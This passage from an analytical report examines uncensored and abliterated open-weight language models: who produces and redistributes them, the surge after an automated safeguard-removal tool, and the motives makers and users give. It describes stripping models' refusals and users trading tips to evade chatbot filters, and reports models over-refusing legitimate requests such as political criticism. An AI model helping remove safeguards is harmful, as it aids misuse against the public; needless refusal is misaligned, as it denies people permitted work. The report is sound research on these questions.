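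Hugging Face hosted over 2 million models when Sokhansanj finished collecting his data, so his 8,608 repositories make up about 0.4% of the site. Lin and colleagues' larger total is about 0.6% of the 1.86 million models hosted at around the same time. Both shares are low partly because the site also hosts image generators, speech recognisers and other models that the researchers did not search for. The share among language models alone must be higher, but none of the studies gives the figure needed to calculate it.

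The repositories in Sokhansanj's study had a total of 43.1 million downloads. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single popular model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 38.4 million. The 43.1 million downloads equal about 2% of the 2.2 billion in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, but the comparison is rough because that study removed repeated downloads by the same user on the same day, while Sokhansanj used the site's public totals.

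Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies a total of about 179 million, four times Sokhansanj's figure. The seven developers' own releases near the top of their list account for about 40% of the downloads, which explains much of the gap.

Even an accurate download total would not show how many people use these models, because some people download the same model repeatedly and some downloads are made by software. For example, the automatic tests for vLLM, a program for running models, download a small language model that nobody intends to use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* attributes the inflated popularity of models from before 2023, probably including GPT-Neo, to automatic downloads of this kind.

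Downloads can also understate use. A company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers, and Hugging Face does not count copies that people get elsewhere. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models on their list had also spread to other hosting sites. Hugging Face gave no download figures for 837 of the repositories Sokhansanj studied.

### What the number of producers suggests

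10a Labs identified at least 1,055 accounts that had produced an uncensored model. Of these, 61% published only one, and together those accounts made less than a fifth of the original uncensored models. The 22 most prolific accounts made 31%, or about 49 each.

Someone who published only one model may have wanted to fix a particular problem, like the many people who fork software because the original lacks a feature they need. But they may also have been a student trying out a technique once, or a newcomer who had not yet had time to publish a second model. More than a third of the producers joined in the last few months of the study, so the share who only ever publish one model will probably be lower than 61%.

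One account worked through 72 families of base models in 79 days, far more than one person would need. People who publish on this scale must have some reason beyond wanting an uncensored model for themselves. They may enjoy the technical work, want a reputation or income, or believe that other people should have these models, and the counts fit all of these motives.

The counts show that successful producers gain an audience. Redistributors made about 1,800 compressed copies of the 192 original models from one account, or more than nine per model. Other producers' models averaged about two copies each. Seeing others repackage each release gives a producer some reason to make more, whatever the original motive was.

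The concentration among producers is probably somewhat exaggerated, because 10a Labs collected everything that 15 prolific producers had published and so was more likely to miss models from obscure ones. An account is also not necessarily one person. 10a Labs reports that the redistributor with the most uncensored models describes itself as a team, but Sokhansanj thought it appeared to be a single contributor.

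### What redistributors select

Redistribution is much more concentrated than production. Three accounts published 52% of the 8,164 compressed copies that 10a Labs found, and the largest published 36%. Sokhansanj found that downloads were similarly concentrated. Five accounts, including both producers and redistributors, received 60.6% of them, and the top twenty received 85.8%. Judging by repository names, he thought most of the accounts belonged to individuals and small teams rather than institutions.

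The three largest redistributors choose models in different ways, as 10a Labs describes them:

- The largest takes requests. Its public request page has about 3,000 discussions, and much of the conversion is automatic.
- Another searched for models with words related to uncensoring in their names or descriptions. Its profile and models have since disappeared from Hugging Face.
- A student developer has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, only 364 of which are uncensored.

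The account that searched for uncensored models clearly wanted them in particular. The student seems to convert almost everything, uncensored or not. The account that takes requests is harder to interpret because its choices reflect what other people ask for.

10a Labs tries to measure this by the percentage of each account's output that is uncensored: 80% for the largest, 74% for the one that searched for such models and 6% for the student. The student's figure is wrong, because 364 out of 26,000 is 1.4%. The company may have calculated the percentages from the models its search returned, not from everything each account had published. If so, the 80% figure would greatly overstate how far the largest account specialises in uncensored models.

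Only 24% of producers also redistribute, which supports treating producers and redistributors as separate groups with separate motives. Redistributors generally take models, including commercial releases, from public pages without any visible arrangement with the producers. For example, when Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored model from a well-known producer, redistributors published 73 compressed copies of it.

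It is less clear how much people rely on these copies. Sokhansanj calculated that compressed models made up 47.5% of repositories but received only 10.1% of downloads, which suggests that many of them attract little interest. Yet the largest redistributor, which publishes compressed copies, alone received 21.5% of downloads. That is hard to reconcile with the 10.1% figure, which is probably too low because he left out the third of repositories whose format he could not determine.

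### Which base models people modify

People seem to modify whichever capable models are popular and small enough to run at home. This explanation is simpler and fits the counts better than annoyance at refusals, which should lead people to modify the strictest models most.

Based on 10a Labs' figures, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen each account for roughly 30% of the uncensored models and copies, well ahead of Google's Gemma and Mistral's models. About 41% of the entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop or an ordinary graphics card. Sokhansanj likewise found that the most common size was about 8 billion parameters.

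The mix of models being modified has changed as new ones have come out. Qwen's share of Sokhansanj's repositories rose from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards, and Gemma's rose from 4.2% to 11.9%. He attributes this to practical advantages, in that Qwen models handle many languages and come with good fine-tuning instructions, and Google publishes Gemma in several sizes. The share of Microsoft's Phi models fell from 3.5% to 1.4% even though the company kept releasing new ones. Sokhansanj suspects that their safeguards are harder to remove. If he is right, the difficulty deterred people even though the models had safeguards to remove.

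People also modify models that refuse relatively little. Sokhansanj tested an unmodified DeepSeek model that complied with 39% of unsafe requests, about twice the average for unmodified models, but someone had still made an uncensored version of it. Such cases suggest that some producers modify a model because it is new or popular, without first finding that it refuses too much, though a few cases do not prove that refusals are unimportant to producers.

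The growing use of Chinese models may have a political motive, because Chinese developers also train their models to avoid subjects the government considers sensitive. According to 10a Labs, the share of new uncensored repositories derived from Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43% and 51%. The company thinks producers simply used what was available, and points out that their preferences vary. One leading producer takes 61% of its base models from Chinese families, while two others take 83% and 69% from Western ones. If the wish to remove Chinese political censorship were widespread, producers' preferences should be more consistent. Some producers could still have had this motive, because a count of base models doesn't show which refusals they wanted to remove.

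### The rise after an automated tool appeared

Producers published about 89 original uncensored models a month between January 2024 and October 2025. In November 2025, people began using a new tool that automates abliteration, and the average rose to about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. The increase may have happened because the tool made the work easier, more people wanted uncensored models, or developers released more base models worth modifying.

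The timing suggests that more of these models appeared because they became easier to make. 10a Labs found no models made with the tool in October and 132 in November, which was 55.5% of that month's originals. Producers previously had to understand how a language model works internally, but with the tool they only had to run a single command. According to WYSU, Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that removing safeguards used to be work for a senior data scientist, but that anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about 400 dollars can now do it.

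The tool cannot explain the whole rise, though. If its users made about 55% of the originals throughout the period, they published roughly 185 a month, and everyone else published roughly 155. Output by other methods would then have been about 70% above the earlier average. Even if none of the tool's users would have produced a model without it, about a quarter of the increase would remain unexplained.

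This estimate could be too high or too low. 10a Labs could not tell how 21% of the originals were made, and for another 17% it knew only that they were abliterated. Some of these may have been made with the new tool, which would increase its share of the rise. But some of the tool's users would otherwise have used an older method, so not every model they made with it was an additional one. The average of 89 also covers 22 months in which activity was generally growing, so output just before the tool appeared may already have been higher.

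Growing demand probably contributed, but there is little sign that it caused the sudden jump. The number of new applications built on uncensored models began rising quickly in mid-2025, several months before the tool appeared. Demand may therefore have encouraged someone to build the tool and others to use it. Monthly downloads of uncensored models would be a better test, but 10a Labs counted repositories, and Sokhansanj's data end in September 2025.

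New base models have caused earlier increases. Sokhansanj noticed that the number of uncensored models jumped after major releases in 2023, including Llama 2 and Mistral's first models, and that growth slowed in 2025 when fewer notable models came out. A similar wave of releases might explain why output by older methods also grew in late 2025, but it would not explain why a tool that nobody had used in October produced more than half of the originals in November. The balance between Chinese and Western base models also changed little, whereas it might have shifted if one important new family had caused the rise.

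The main cause therefore seems to be that removing safeguards became easier. Demand and new base models probably account for some of the rest. The tool helped existing producers and attracted new ones, and the number of producers grew from about 640 to at least 1,055. Many of the newcomers may have wanted to remove safeguards for a long time, but not enough to learn the older methods.

Of the tool's users, 48.7% published just one model, compared with 69–75% of those who used fine-tuning methods, and the tool's users published 4.6 models each on average. If most had wanted to fix one annoying model, more of them should have stopped after one. The pattern looks more like a hobby or a search for an audience than a response to a single need, although people may also publish repeatedly because it takes so little effort.

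## The reasons that makers give

Some makers of uncensored models have publicly explained their reasons. Much of the case for these models comes from two programmers, Eric Hartford and Philipp Emanuel Weidmann. In his May 2023 essay *Uncensored Models*, Hartford gave four reasons why such models should exist. Weidmann, a German mathematician who died in November 2026, wrote the tool that automated abliteration and defended it in interviews with NPR and the Financial Times.

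The makers who have publicly explained their reasons are a small and unusual group, and nobody seems to have surveyed makers in general, as researchers have surveyed people who fork software. Makers who write essays or talk to reporters probably care more about principle than those who upload a model without comment. Someone who removed a model's safeguards to commit fraud would have good reason to keep quiet, so the absence of criminal motives from makers' statements does not show that such motives are rare.

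Even a candid maker may give reasons that justify the work but didn't motivate it. One reader commented on Hartford's essay that, for all his talk of justice, he just wanted erotic role-play. Hartford had openly listed erotic role-play as a legitimate use, and he summed up his case as "science and freedom and composability and sexy stories and the lulz" ("lulz" is internet slang for amusement). His arguments are still worth testing, because a mismatch between what a maker's arguments support and what the maker does may point to another motive.

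### Different values for different users

Many open models from 2023 learned to answer questions from examples that ChatGPT wrote, so they also learned its refusals. Hartford thought these refusals reflected American popular culture, American law and a liberal political outlook. The people who trained the models had not chosen those values, and their users might live anywhere. He argued that every group, whether Democrats, Republicans, Christians or Muslims, deserves a model that suits it, and that OpenAI has no special claim to decide what is right for all of them.

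This argument is strongest for questions on which whole societies disagree, such as sexual morality. It gives little reason to remove refusals to explain how to make a bomb, since people of most religions and parties would presumably accept those refusals. Hartford thought that public chatbots should resist answering such questions.

Another reader asked how Hartford could recognise a biased answer, and whether he would replace the model's bias with his own. The objection is fair, because identifying biased answers requires some idea of what an unbiased one looks like. Removing a model's refusals also doesn't make its answers reflect Muslim or Christian values any more than ChatGPT's do, and some religious groups might want a model that refuses more.

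Hartford's fourth reason, which he called composability, partly answers this. He wanted a model that follows instructions but has no refusals of its own, so that each group could add the values it prefers. He told the reporter for 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI* that he did not oppose alignment, by which he meant a model's trained values and refusals. He thought whoever runs the service should choose them. A Catholic charity and Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions, could then build on the same model.

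At least one company, the start-up Abliteration.ai, works partly this way. It sells access to models without refusals and gives customers a moderation layer where they can set their own limits, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*.

Composability makes less sense as a reason when someone runs the model at home, where there is no service provider to add anything. A group also doesn't strictly need to start from a model with no refusals, since it could train an ordinary model further and change only the answers it dislikes. If makers mainly wanted to serve different cultures, they would presumably publish models with different values as well as models with none. Some may do so, but the researchers who counted uncensored models searched for words like "uncensored" and would probably have missed models with different values.

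### Fiction, curiosity and security work

Hartford also argued that refusals get in the way of legitimate work. A novelist may need characters who murder and torture, as in *Game of Thrones*. Erotic role-play is legal, whatever others think of it, and wondering how a bomb works is quite different from building one. He found a milder example in the training data of a model called WizardLM. The request was to play a spy and hide the words "meet me tonight" in a list of quotes about success, and the recorded answer was a refusal on the grounds that espionage is illegal.

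Some people who worry about uncensored models accept part of this argument. Noam Schwartz, whose company tests AI models for safety, told NPR that models without guardrails could help catch criminals and assist cybersecurity research. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at the counter-terrorism consortium NCITE, said the police might use one to simulate terrorist attacks. Abliteration.ai uses the security argument to sell its product. Its co-founder says defenders need to imitate attackers to "move as fast as possible".

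According to WYSU, Hunter worries mainly about the encouragement that models give, and less about the information. This is a serious objection to the argument from curiosity, in which Hartford treats a model as a kind of reference book. Hunter has seen abliterated models respond to a plan for a bomb with bubbly enthusiasm, and he fears the effect on someone who has nobody else to talk to.

Weidmann answered concerns about misuse by saying that AI is an information system much like a search engine, and that criminals will use it because people can use any tool for many purposes. But a chatbot can also encourage someone to carry out a harmful plan, which a search engine doesn't do. A better reply is that safety training doesn't fully prevent this either. Parents have accused popular chatbots with guardrails of encouraging their children to harm themselves. The question is then how much worse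 an uncensored model is, which nobody can answer by comparing AI with a search engine.

Hartford's examples also only partly support removing all of a model's safety training. A novelist needs a model that can write a cruel character, but has no obvious use for one that gives working instructions to a poisoner. Even security work may not require complete removal. SC Media reports that some firms value uncensored models for red-teaming (attacking a system to test its defences), while others prefer to fine-tune existing models.

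Makers could reply that removing all refusals is easier than removing only some. They do it once, and the same model serves novelists, security testers and the curious, without anyone having to list in advance what each will ask. This convenience is a believable reason, and it would explain why a maker annoyed by a few silly refusals might publish a model that has none.

### Knives, cars and a person's own computer

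Hartford's best-known argument is about control: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He wrote that his toaster, car, lighter and knife all do as he wishes, and he saw no reason why a model running on his machine should decide whether to answer him. He closed the essay by telling readers that they are responsible for what they do with a model's output, just as they are with a knife, a car or a lighter.

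The point is strongest for a model that runs only on a private computer. When a company hosts a chatbot, refusals protect the company from lawsuits and bad publicity, as Hartford acknowledged. They protect the company much less when someone runs the model at home, and that person gains nothing from them. The programmers who removed the usage reporting from Microsoft's code editor had a similar complaint.

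His comparison with knives is partly sound, because people generally blame a stabbing on the attacker and not on the company that made the knife, and a ban on kitchen knives would burden many cooks to stop a few attackers. His comparison with cars helps his case less, because it supports having some rules for models. Most countries require drivers to hold a licence and cars to meet safety standards, and an owner who removes the brakes may not drive the car on public roads.

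Unlike a knife, a model may also supply expertise that its user lacks. This matters more when the model is more capable and when the same information is harder to find in a library, so the comparison was probably closer in 2023 than it is now.

404 Media instead compared these models to the downloadable blueprints for a 3D-printed gun, and admitted that society has not worked out what to do about those. Anyone can copy a blueprint or a model almost for free, which is not true of a knife. But a gun has few uses and a language model has thousands, most of them mundane, so the right comparison is probably somewhere between the knife and the blueprint.

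Hartford could answer the point about cars by saying that traffic rules exist because roads are public, and that a model at home is more like a car on private land. That seems right as long as both the model and what he does with it stay there. (He also owned only the computer, and held the model under a licence.)

### Publishing a modified copy

Hartford published the models he had changed, and Weidmann published a tool that others could use to change models themselves. A right to control one's own computer does not obviously cover either act, because publication affects what other people can do with their computers.

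The simplest extension of the argument is that other people also own computers and may run whatever model they like, and a publisher only helps them do so. This is persuasive if almost none of them will harm anyone. But people usually expect more care from someone who supplies a thing than from someone who keeps it. A man may keep a car without brakes in his garage, but most people would object if he gave it to a stranger.

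Someone who publishes a model cannot choose who uses it, and cannot recall the copies others have made after a change of mind. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, objects that powerful models are now available to anyone "regardless of intent" and calls abliterated models "certainly problematic".

Hartford told 404 Media that "the information is already in the base model". If so, his versions contain no dangerous knowledge that the originals lacked. But they make that knowledge easier to get, and people would have no reason to remove refusals if doing so made no practical difference.

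Recent producers have a better defence than Hartford's, because one more uncensored model on Hugging Face may make little difference to what a determined person can get. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), reprinted from the Financial Times, describes how that newspaper removed the safeguards from one of Meta's models in under ten minutes. The same argument is a poor defence for the people who made the process so easy.

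Whatever their real motives, producers have a practical reason to write about research, fiction or freedom on a model's page, because GitHub and Hugging Face both seem to give considerable weight to whether a purpose is openly harmful. GitHub told the Financial Times that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks, but allows code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and helps security researchers. Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face removed one model that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks and left many other uncensored models online. Researchers who read model pages should allow for this incentive.

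### Who decides what a model may say

Weidmann's main argument was about power. He told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and that this creates "a stifling intellectual climate that I do not want to work in". He also feared that if only powerful people had unrestricted models, this would "lock in power structures forever".

He developed the idea in a farewell message to users of his tool shortly before his death. According to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, he expected AI to become the lens through which people see the world. Whoever controls the models would then influence what people think as well as what they say, so he concluded that control over AI would become a question of freedom of thought. Newsbomb's Greek report *«Η μάχη για την ελευθερία της σκέψης»* ("The battle for freedom of thought") gives the same account.

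People with no connection to uncensored models share parts of this concern. In *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, an essay for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2025) recalls George Orwell's view that expensive, complex weapons such as tanks favour despots, whereas muskets and rifles are democratic. Stanley thought ChatGPT looked like a tank when it appeared. Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann, guests on MCML's *Digdeep Podcast* (2026), warn that the mechanisms that protect AI from misinformation and harmful content can also be used for censorship.

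Politicians can also pressure AI developers more easily when there are only a few of them. Mchangama's *Don't Jawbone AI Companies* describes a Senate hearing at which Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Google's Gemma had invented defamatory stories about her. She told a Google executive to shut the model down, and the next day the company disabled consumer access.

The Gemma case supports open weights more clearly than it supports removing refusals. Anyone who had already downloaded Gemma could keep running it unmodified, whatever the senator said. Removing refusals frees them only from the decisions Google made before release. Weidmann would have said that those decisions matter too, and they may, but objecting to them is a narrower complaint than being cut off from AI altogether.

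Uncensored models also probably do little to even out power. Governments and large companies have better models, far more computing power and staff who know how to use them, and removing the refusals from a smaller model changes none of that. WYSU reports that open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, but that the gap may matter in areas such as cybersecurity. Weidmann could fairly reply that a slightly older model without restrictions is still worth having. A harder problem for his argument is that uncensored models can also empower criminals, just as muskets armed bandits as well as ordinary citizens, so Kurtz's objection applies here too.

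Weidmann's argument also doesn't seem to justify removing every refusal. A model's refusal to help with a nerve agent does not entrench anyone's political position, so a person who feared concentrated power could leave that refusal in place. His best reply, which Ball and Hackemann's warning suggests, would be that the same companies use the same methods to train models to refuse weapons requests and political ones. People who let these companies decide what models refuse about weapons may find it hard to limit that authority later. How convincing this reply is depends on whether models already refuse legitimate political requests.

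Weidmann's actions broadly matched what he said. He told NPR he was working to keep his tool available in case hosting sites took down abliterated models. DonanımHaber reports that the tool's last version added options for reducing repetition and excessive flattery in a model's answers. Neither option has much to do with forbidden subjects, which suggests he wanted users to control their models' behavior in general.

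### Money and standing

Makers rarely present income as a reason, but some have received money or asked for it. Hartford's blog profile includes a donation page and two cryptocurrency addresses. This is weak evidence of a financial motive, because a donation link is easy to add and the profile does not show whether anyone gave him anything.

Hartford's grant is better documented. In August 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) announced funding for open-source AI developers. *Supporting the Open Source AI Community* (Bornstein and Radovanovic, 2023) listed "removing censorship from LLM outputs" among the work that advances the field. The firm offered grants instead of investments so that developers could continue without pressure to make a profit. Hartford told 404 Media that a16z paid for the computing on one of his projects and had no control over the work. Its only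 condition was that it could decide whether he thanked the firm when he released the model. The firm also planned a dinner where recipients could meet, hoping this might lead to ideas for new companies.

The grant cannot explain why Hartford started, since he had already published several uncensored models and his essay by May. It mainly helped him continue, by removing a cost that might have stopped him. Other producers may also have taken it as a sign that a leading investor approved of the work. But the firm's interests were wider than uncensoring. *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation* (Radovanovic and Bornstein, 2025), which announced a third round of grants, focused on measuring what leading models can do and testing their limits.

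Venice.ai's motive is clearer, because it sells the results. It commissioned Hartford to make an uncensored version of a Mistral model, and claims that this version has a refusal rate of only 2.2%. 10a Labs found that Venice charged 20 cents per million input tokens (words or parts of words) for an uncensored model and 50 cents for one meant for role-play. Venice also sells models that generate explicit images. Its catalogue of 144 models also includes mainstream ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so Venice seems to treat the lack of refusals as one feature that some customers will pay for.

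We can learn less about Hartford from the commission. He may have believed everything in his essay and still been glad of the work, and 10a Labs does not report his fee. But he acquired a commercial interest in models he had defended on principle. Other producers could see that a hobby had led to a grant and then to a paying client, and some may have hoped for the same.

Weidmann gave his tool away as open-source software, and others have profited from it, including Venice, which sells a model made with it. But he clearly gained standing. He told the Financial Times in May 2026 that people had used the tool to make over 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. By the time of his death, he put the downloads on Hugging Face at more than 100 million, according to the news aggregator HeadTopics.

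Weidmann gave these figures to a reporter himself, and they are hard to check. 10a Labs' data imply that people had made roughly 800 original models with the tool by early March, so his 3,500 may include compressed copies. The later download figure is more than twice the total that Sokhansanj found for all the uncensored repositories in his study up to September 2025. Automatic downloads could account for some of it.

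He also told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. That was too soon for anyone to have discovered through ordinary use that the model refused too much. He may have enjoyed the race, or wanted to show Google that its safeguards were pointless, which would fit his political argument. It is difficult to tell whether he acted from pride or principle. He ended his farewell message by saying that in times like these people should be proud to be labelled heretics.

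Income and reputation are less likely to motivate the 61% of producers who have published only one uncensored model, since a single upload seldom brings much of either.

### Removing state censorship

In February 2025, the American AI search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a modified version of DeepSeek's R1 named after the year of the Declaration of Independence. Perplexity wrote in the model card that it had trained the model further "to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship" and make its answers unbiased and accurate. The company tested the model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, with human annotators and other language models judging how likely it was to evade a question or sanitise the answer. It also reported that the changes had not harmed the model's mathematics or reasoning.

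Perplexity had a business reason as well as a principled one. R1 performed nearly as well as the leading reasoning models at much lower cost, and The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* names R1's handling of censored topics as its main limitation. eWeek quotes the company's blog as saying that it could not use R1's reasoning without first reducing the bias and censorship. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives the example of a question about what would happen to Nvidia's share price if China invaded Taiwan. A search company will disappoint investors if its model avoids that question.

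Perplexity did not have to publish the weights, since it could have kept the improved model for its own customers. It may have released them out of principle or for publicity, and the model's patriotic name would suit either motive.

Removing political censorship differs from removing refusals about harm, because refusing to discuss a massacre protects a government from criticism, while refusing to help with a poisoning protects the victim. Perplexity also wanted a model that gave accurate answers about subjects R1 had avoided, whereas someone who removes every refusal may care only that the model answers.

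The two can still overlap. Perplexity called its model "uncensored", the same word Hartford uses, and the model card reports no test of whether it still refused dangerous requests. The company also claimed to have made the model unbiased, which raises the question Hartford's reader asked about whose idea of bias applies. An American company made a political judgement about which of a Chinese model's answers were propaganda, although it was probably right about many of them.

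The problem extends beyond Chinese models. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, asked models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI for material critical of various governments. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict free expression, compared with 14% for more permissive countries. The researchers sent their requests from Australia to computers mostly in the United States, so the models were often refusing to criticise repressive governments for people well outside those governments' reach. The Oversight Board does not claim that the developers intended this.

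That finding strengthens Weidmann's argument, because it shows models refusing the kind of political speech he wanted to protect. It also makes selective changes look better than removing every refusal. Perplexity set out to change R1's answers on politically sensitive subjects and made no case for a model that would help with weapons. Producers who remove every refusal could cite political censorship, but that would explain only some of the refusals they remove.

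## The reasons that users give

Many people who download uncensored models discuss them online. The fullest study of these discussions covers r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run open-weight models on their own computers. The forum is named after Meta's Llama, but members discuss models from any developer.

### The r/LocalLLaMA study

Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from between March 2023 and January 2025. They used software to sort the posts into 56 topics, chose 23 relevant to their questions, and sampled from the posts with the most comments. One researcher read the sample and labelled remarks by theme, then discussed the labels with the rest of the team. The team did not measure how often a second reader would choose the same labels.

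The paper describes its sample both as 134 posts with 2,270 comments and as 124 posts with 14,813 comments. An appendix lists the posts by topic, and those counts add up to 132. Perhaps the threads contained 14,813 comments and the researcher labelled 2,270 of them, but the paper doesn't explain the difference, so readers can't work out what share of comments mentioned a given theme.

The findings about why members use open models come from only 55 of the posts. The researcher applied 1,257 labels to those posts, grouped under 14 themes. The largest theme, with 314 labels, was open source, including what the term means and how governments might regulate it. The table shows the themes most closely related to motives.

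| Theme | Labels | Most common subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Tinkering | 284 | Building tools (219), experimenting and learning (46) |
| Cost | 144 | Whether large companies can run models more cheaply (54), already owning the hardware (27) |
| Privacy | 129 | Keeping sensitive data off other people's computers (89) |
| Roleplay | 42 | Approval of roleplay (24), sexual demand as a spur to progress (9) |
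| Censorship | 34 | Objections to censoring models (26), uncensored models as a truer picture of people (8) |
| Independence | 28 | Not depending on one supplier (12), permanent ownership (9) |

Most of these interests have nothing to do with refusals. One member had a local model sort the day's news by interest. Another, a software developer, wanted to understand how models work before AI threatened developers' jobs. A third calculated that a task that used 20 dollars of electricity at home would have cost 400 dollars on the cheapest hosted service. Members also complained that companies changed hosted models without warning and broke work that depended on them. An open-weight model with its safety training intact would suit all these people.

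### Why the counts do not measure demand for uncensored models

Roleplay and censorship together account for 76 of the 1,257 labels, or about 6%. The researcher labelled remarks rather than people, so this figure is not the share of members who want models without safeguards. A member who often argued about censorship could be counted several times, and one who downloaded an uncensored model without commenting would not be counted at all.

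The choice of threads also affects the totals. One of the 23 topics was the cost of hosting models, which prompted remarks about cost. The full sample included threads announcing two uncensored models, but the researchers seem to have used these to study how members work together, so the people most interested in such models may have contributed little to the counts of motives.

A theme can also include people who disagree with it. The cost theme includes members who thought hosted models were cheaper, one of whom estimated that an Apple laptop would have to run at full capacity for six years to pay for itself. Seven of the 42 remarks labelled as roleplay said that roleplay with a model gave poor results or was risky.

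The 6% figure could also be too low, because motives overlap. Someone who writes erotic fiction with a model has reason to want privacy and may mention only that. Someone who says they enjoy tinkering may be experimenting with refusals. The study also ends ten months before the tool that automated abliteration came into use, so it can't include people who became interested because of it.

The counts are better evidence about open models in general. They suggest that people run models at home for many reasons, and that most of what they discuss would interest them even if no model ever refused a request.

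### What members say about uncensored models

Lee and colleagues report that members called the safety filters on commercial models "paternalistic" and wanted to set their own standards. One member compared a model limited for safety to "a dull knife that can't cut", complaining that safety makes the tool worse at its job. Hartford had also mentioned knives, but to argue that owners should control what they own.

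Members used uncensored models for purposes ranging from horror stories to erotic roleplay. Some defended erotic roleplay as an outlet and a safer alternative to pornography. One woman preferred it because she thought pornography was made for men, had too little emotion, and put women in positions that looked painful. Another member saw little difference between roleplay and a video game. But a person who had roleplayed with other people for years had no interest in doing it with a model, because they enjoyed writing with someone who understood and cared.

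Other members believed that filtering damages a model's reasoning. One argued that people naturally say sexual things when they flirt or fall in love, so a model trained to avoid such language must understand people less well. Researchers can test this claim, and members' confidence in it is weak evidence that it is true. Even if it is false, believing it could lead someone to choose an uncensored model for ordinary work and never ask it anything that another model would refuse.

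Members also doubted that restricting models would stop criminals. One asked whether people would give up scamming others if language models did not exist. Scams would continue, but a model could help one scammer reach many more victims. A better argument was that if Hugging Face removed these models, people would get them from less trustworthy places, where files are more likely to contain malicious code. That is a reason to keep the models on Hugging Face, but it doesn't explain why people want them.

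The researcher gave 85 labels to remarks about regulation, more than twice as many as to remarks about censorship. Some members suspected that large companies would use safety rules to shut out competitors. Their suspicion resembles Weidmann's worry about concentrated power, but these members mainly feared losing access to open models, whether or not the models refused requests.

Lee and colleagues conclude that members saw little risk in the misuse of fine-tuned models. Their counts on risk in general are more balanced, with 14 labels for remarks that rated it high and 14 for remarks that rated it low. (The paper gives the theme's total as 20, so some remarks may have received both labels.) In the paper's example, a worried member thought that companies selling "long-term relationships" with chatbots isolated people and probably harvested their data. Another warned that roleplay could distort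 a person's view of others. Both were worried about harm to lonely users rather than about people using models to make bombs. People who think uncensored models are dangerous have little reason to spend time on a forum like this one, so it is a poor place to look for their objections.

### Discussions on Hugging Face

People also discuss models on Hugging Face, where each model has its own discussion page. *When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied a random sample of 662 threads about 38 popular models. Half of the threads were about models that handle images or sound as well as text. Two annotators gave each thread one or more subject labels.

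Only two threads were about content moderation, while 85 were about getting permission to download a model and 49 were about fine-tuning. Most of the complaints about permission concerned Llama, because Meta makes people apply for it. People who asked about fine-tuning wanted, for example, to improve a model's Korean or teach it to read handwriting.

The count of two threads out of 662 probably understates how many users dislike refusals. People mostly use these pages to ask for help, and a user who dislikes a model's refusals can download an uncensored version instead of complaining to the developer. Nearly all the models in the sample were also well-known releases rather than uncensored derivatives. Liu and colleagues left out models whose pages were mostly political or non-technical debate, such as R1 1776, from which Perplexity removed Chinese censorship. This suited a study of technical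 problems, but it excluded users who were especially likely to talk about censorship.

Even so, the result is consistent with the r/LocalLLaMA study. Users of open models spend much more time discussing how to get a model and make it work than what it refuses.

### Roleplay and sexual content

Refusals matter more to people who use chatbots for fiction. Much of the evidence comes from Character.AI, a hosted service with over 20 million active users, where people create characters for themselves and others to talk to. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) covers the opening messages of 2.1 million characters. The themes of these messages include arranged marriages, toxic relationships and roleplay that explores gender.

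In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) studied 2,468 characters, including the most popular on the site, and 2,078 Reddit posts from its users. Users often wanted an intimate story with a powerful or dangerous man, such as a mafia boss, or an adventure set in a game or anime series they already knew. Some of the stories involved kidnapping, torture or an abusive partner. Other users wanted the characters' help to get past writer's block or finish a piece of fan fiction.

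A small group of users complained that characters turned sexual without warning, which some found distressing. Far more were frustrated that characters were not sexual enough. The service's filters could cut off a reply midway, sometimes at the most exciting point in the story. Users also thought that stricter filtering had made the characters duller and more forgetful. They could be right, but a company may change its model for several reasons at once, such as to save money, and users can't tell which change caused the problem. Some users shared tips for getting around the filters.

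These posts are good evidence that people want sexual and violent fiction, and that refusals annoy them. They are not a fair sample of users, because the researchers collected 830 of the posts to study people who felt addicted to the service. The paper also doesn't report how many of the posts were complaints about too little sexual content.

It is less clear that this annoyance leads people to uncensored open-weight models. Kieserman and colleagues suggest that users may leave for less regulated platforms if a service restricts its characters too much, but they did not follow anyone who left. Someone who uses Character.AI on a phone would find it much easier to switch to another hosted service than to buy a graphics card and learn to run a model at home. That service may run an uncensored model, as Venice does, so these users could add to demand for such models without downloading one.

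There is some direct evidence that people use modified models for sexual content. Members of r/LocalLLaMA defended erotic roleplay, and NPR reports that several users of the social network X said they had used abliterated models to make pornography. Users may be more willing to admit this under a pseudonym than makers are under their own names, which is one reason to take users' statements seriously.

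Adults who want to write erotica at home can fairly complain about filters that a company designed partly to protect children. Character.AI, which had many young users, announced in October 2025 that it would ban those under 18. But a downloaded model has no age check, so a teenager could use it as easily as an adult.

### Professionals and refusals

Security professionals have the best-documented complaint. They have to study attack code in order to stop attacks, so their requests often resemble an attacker's.

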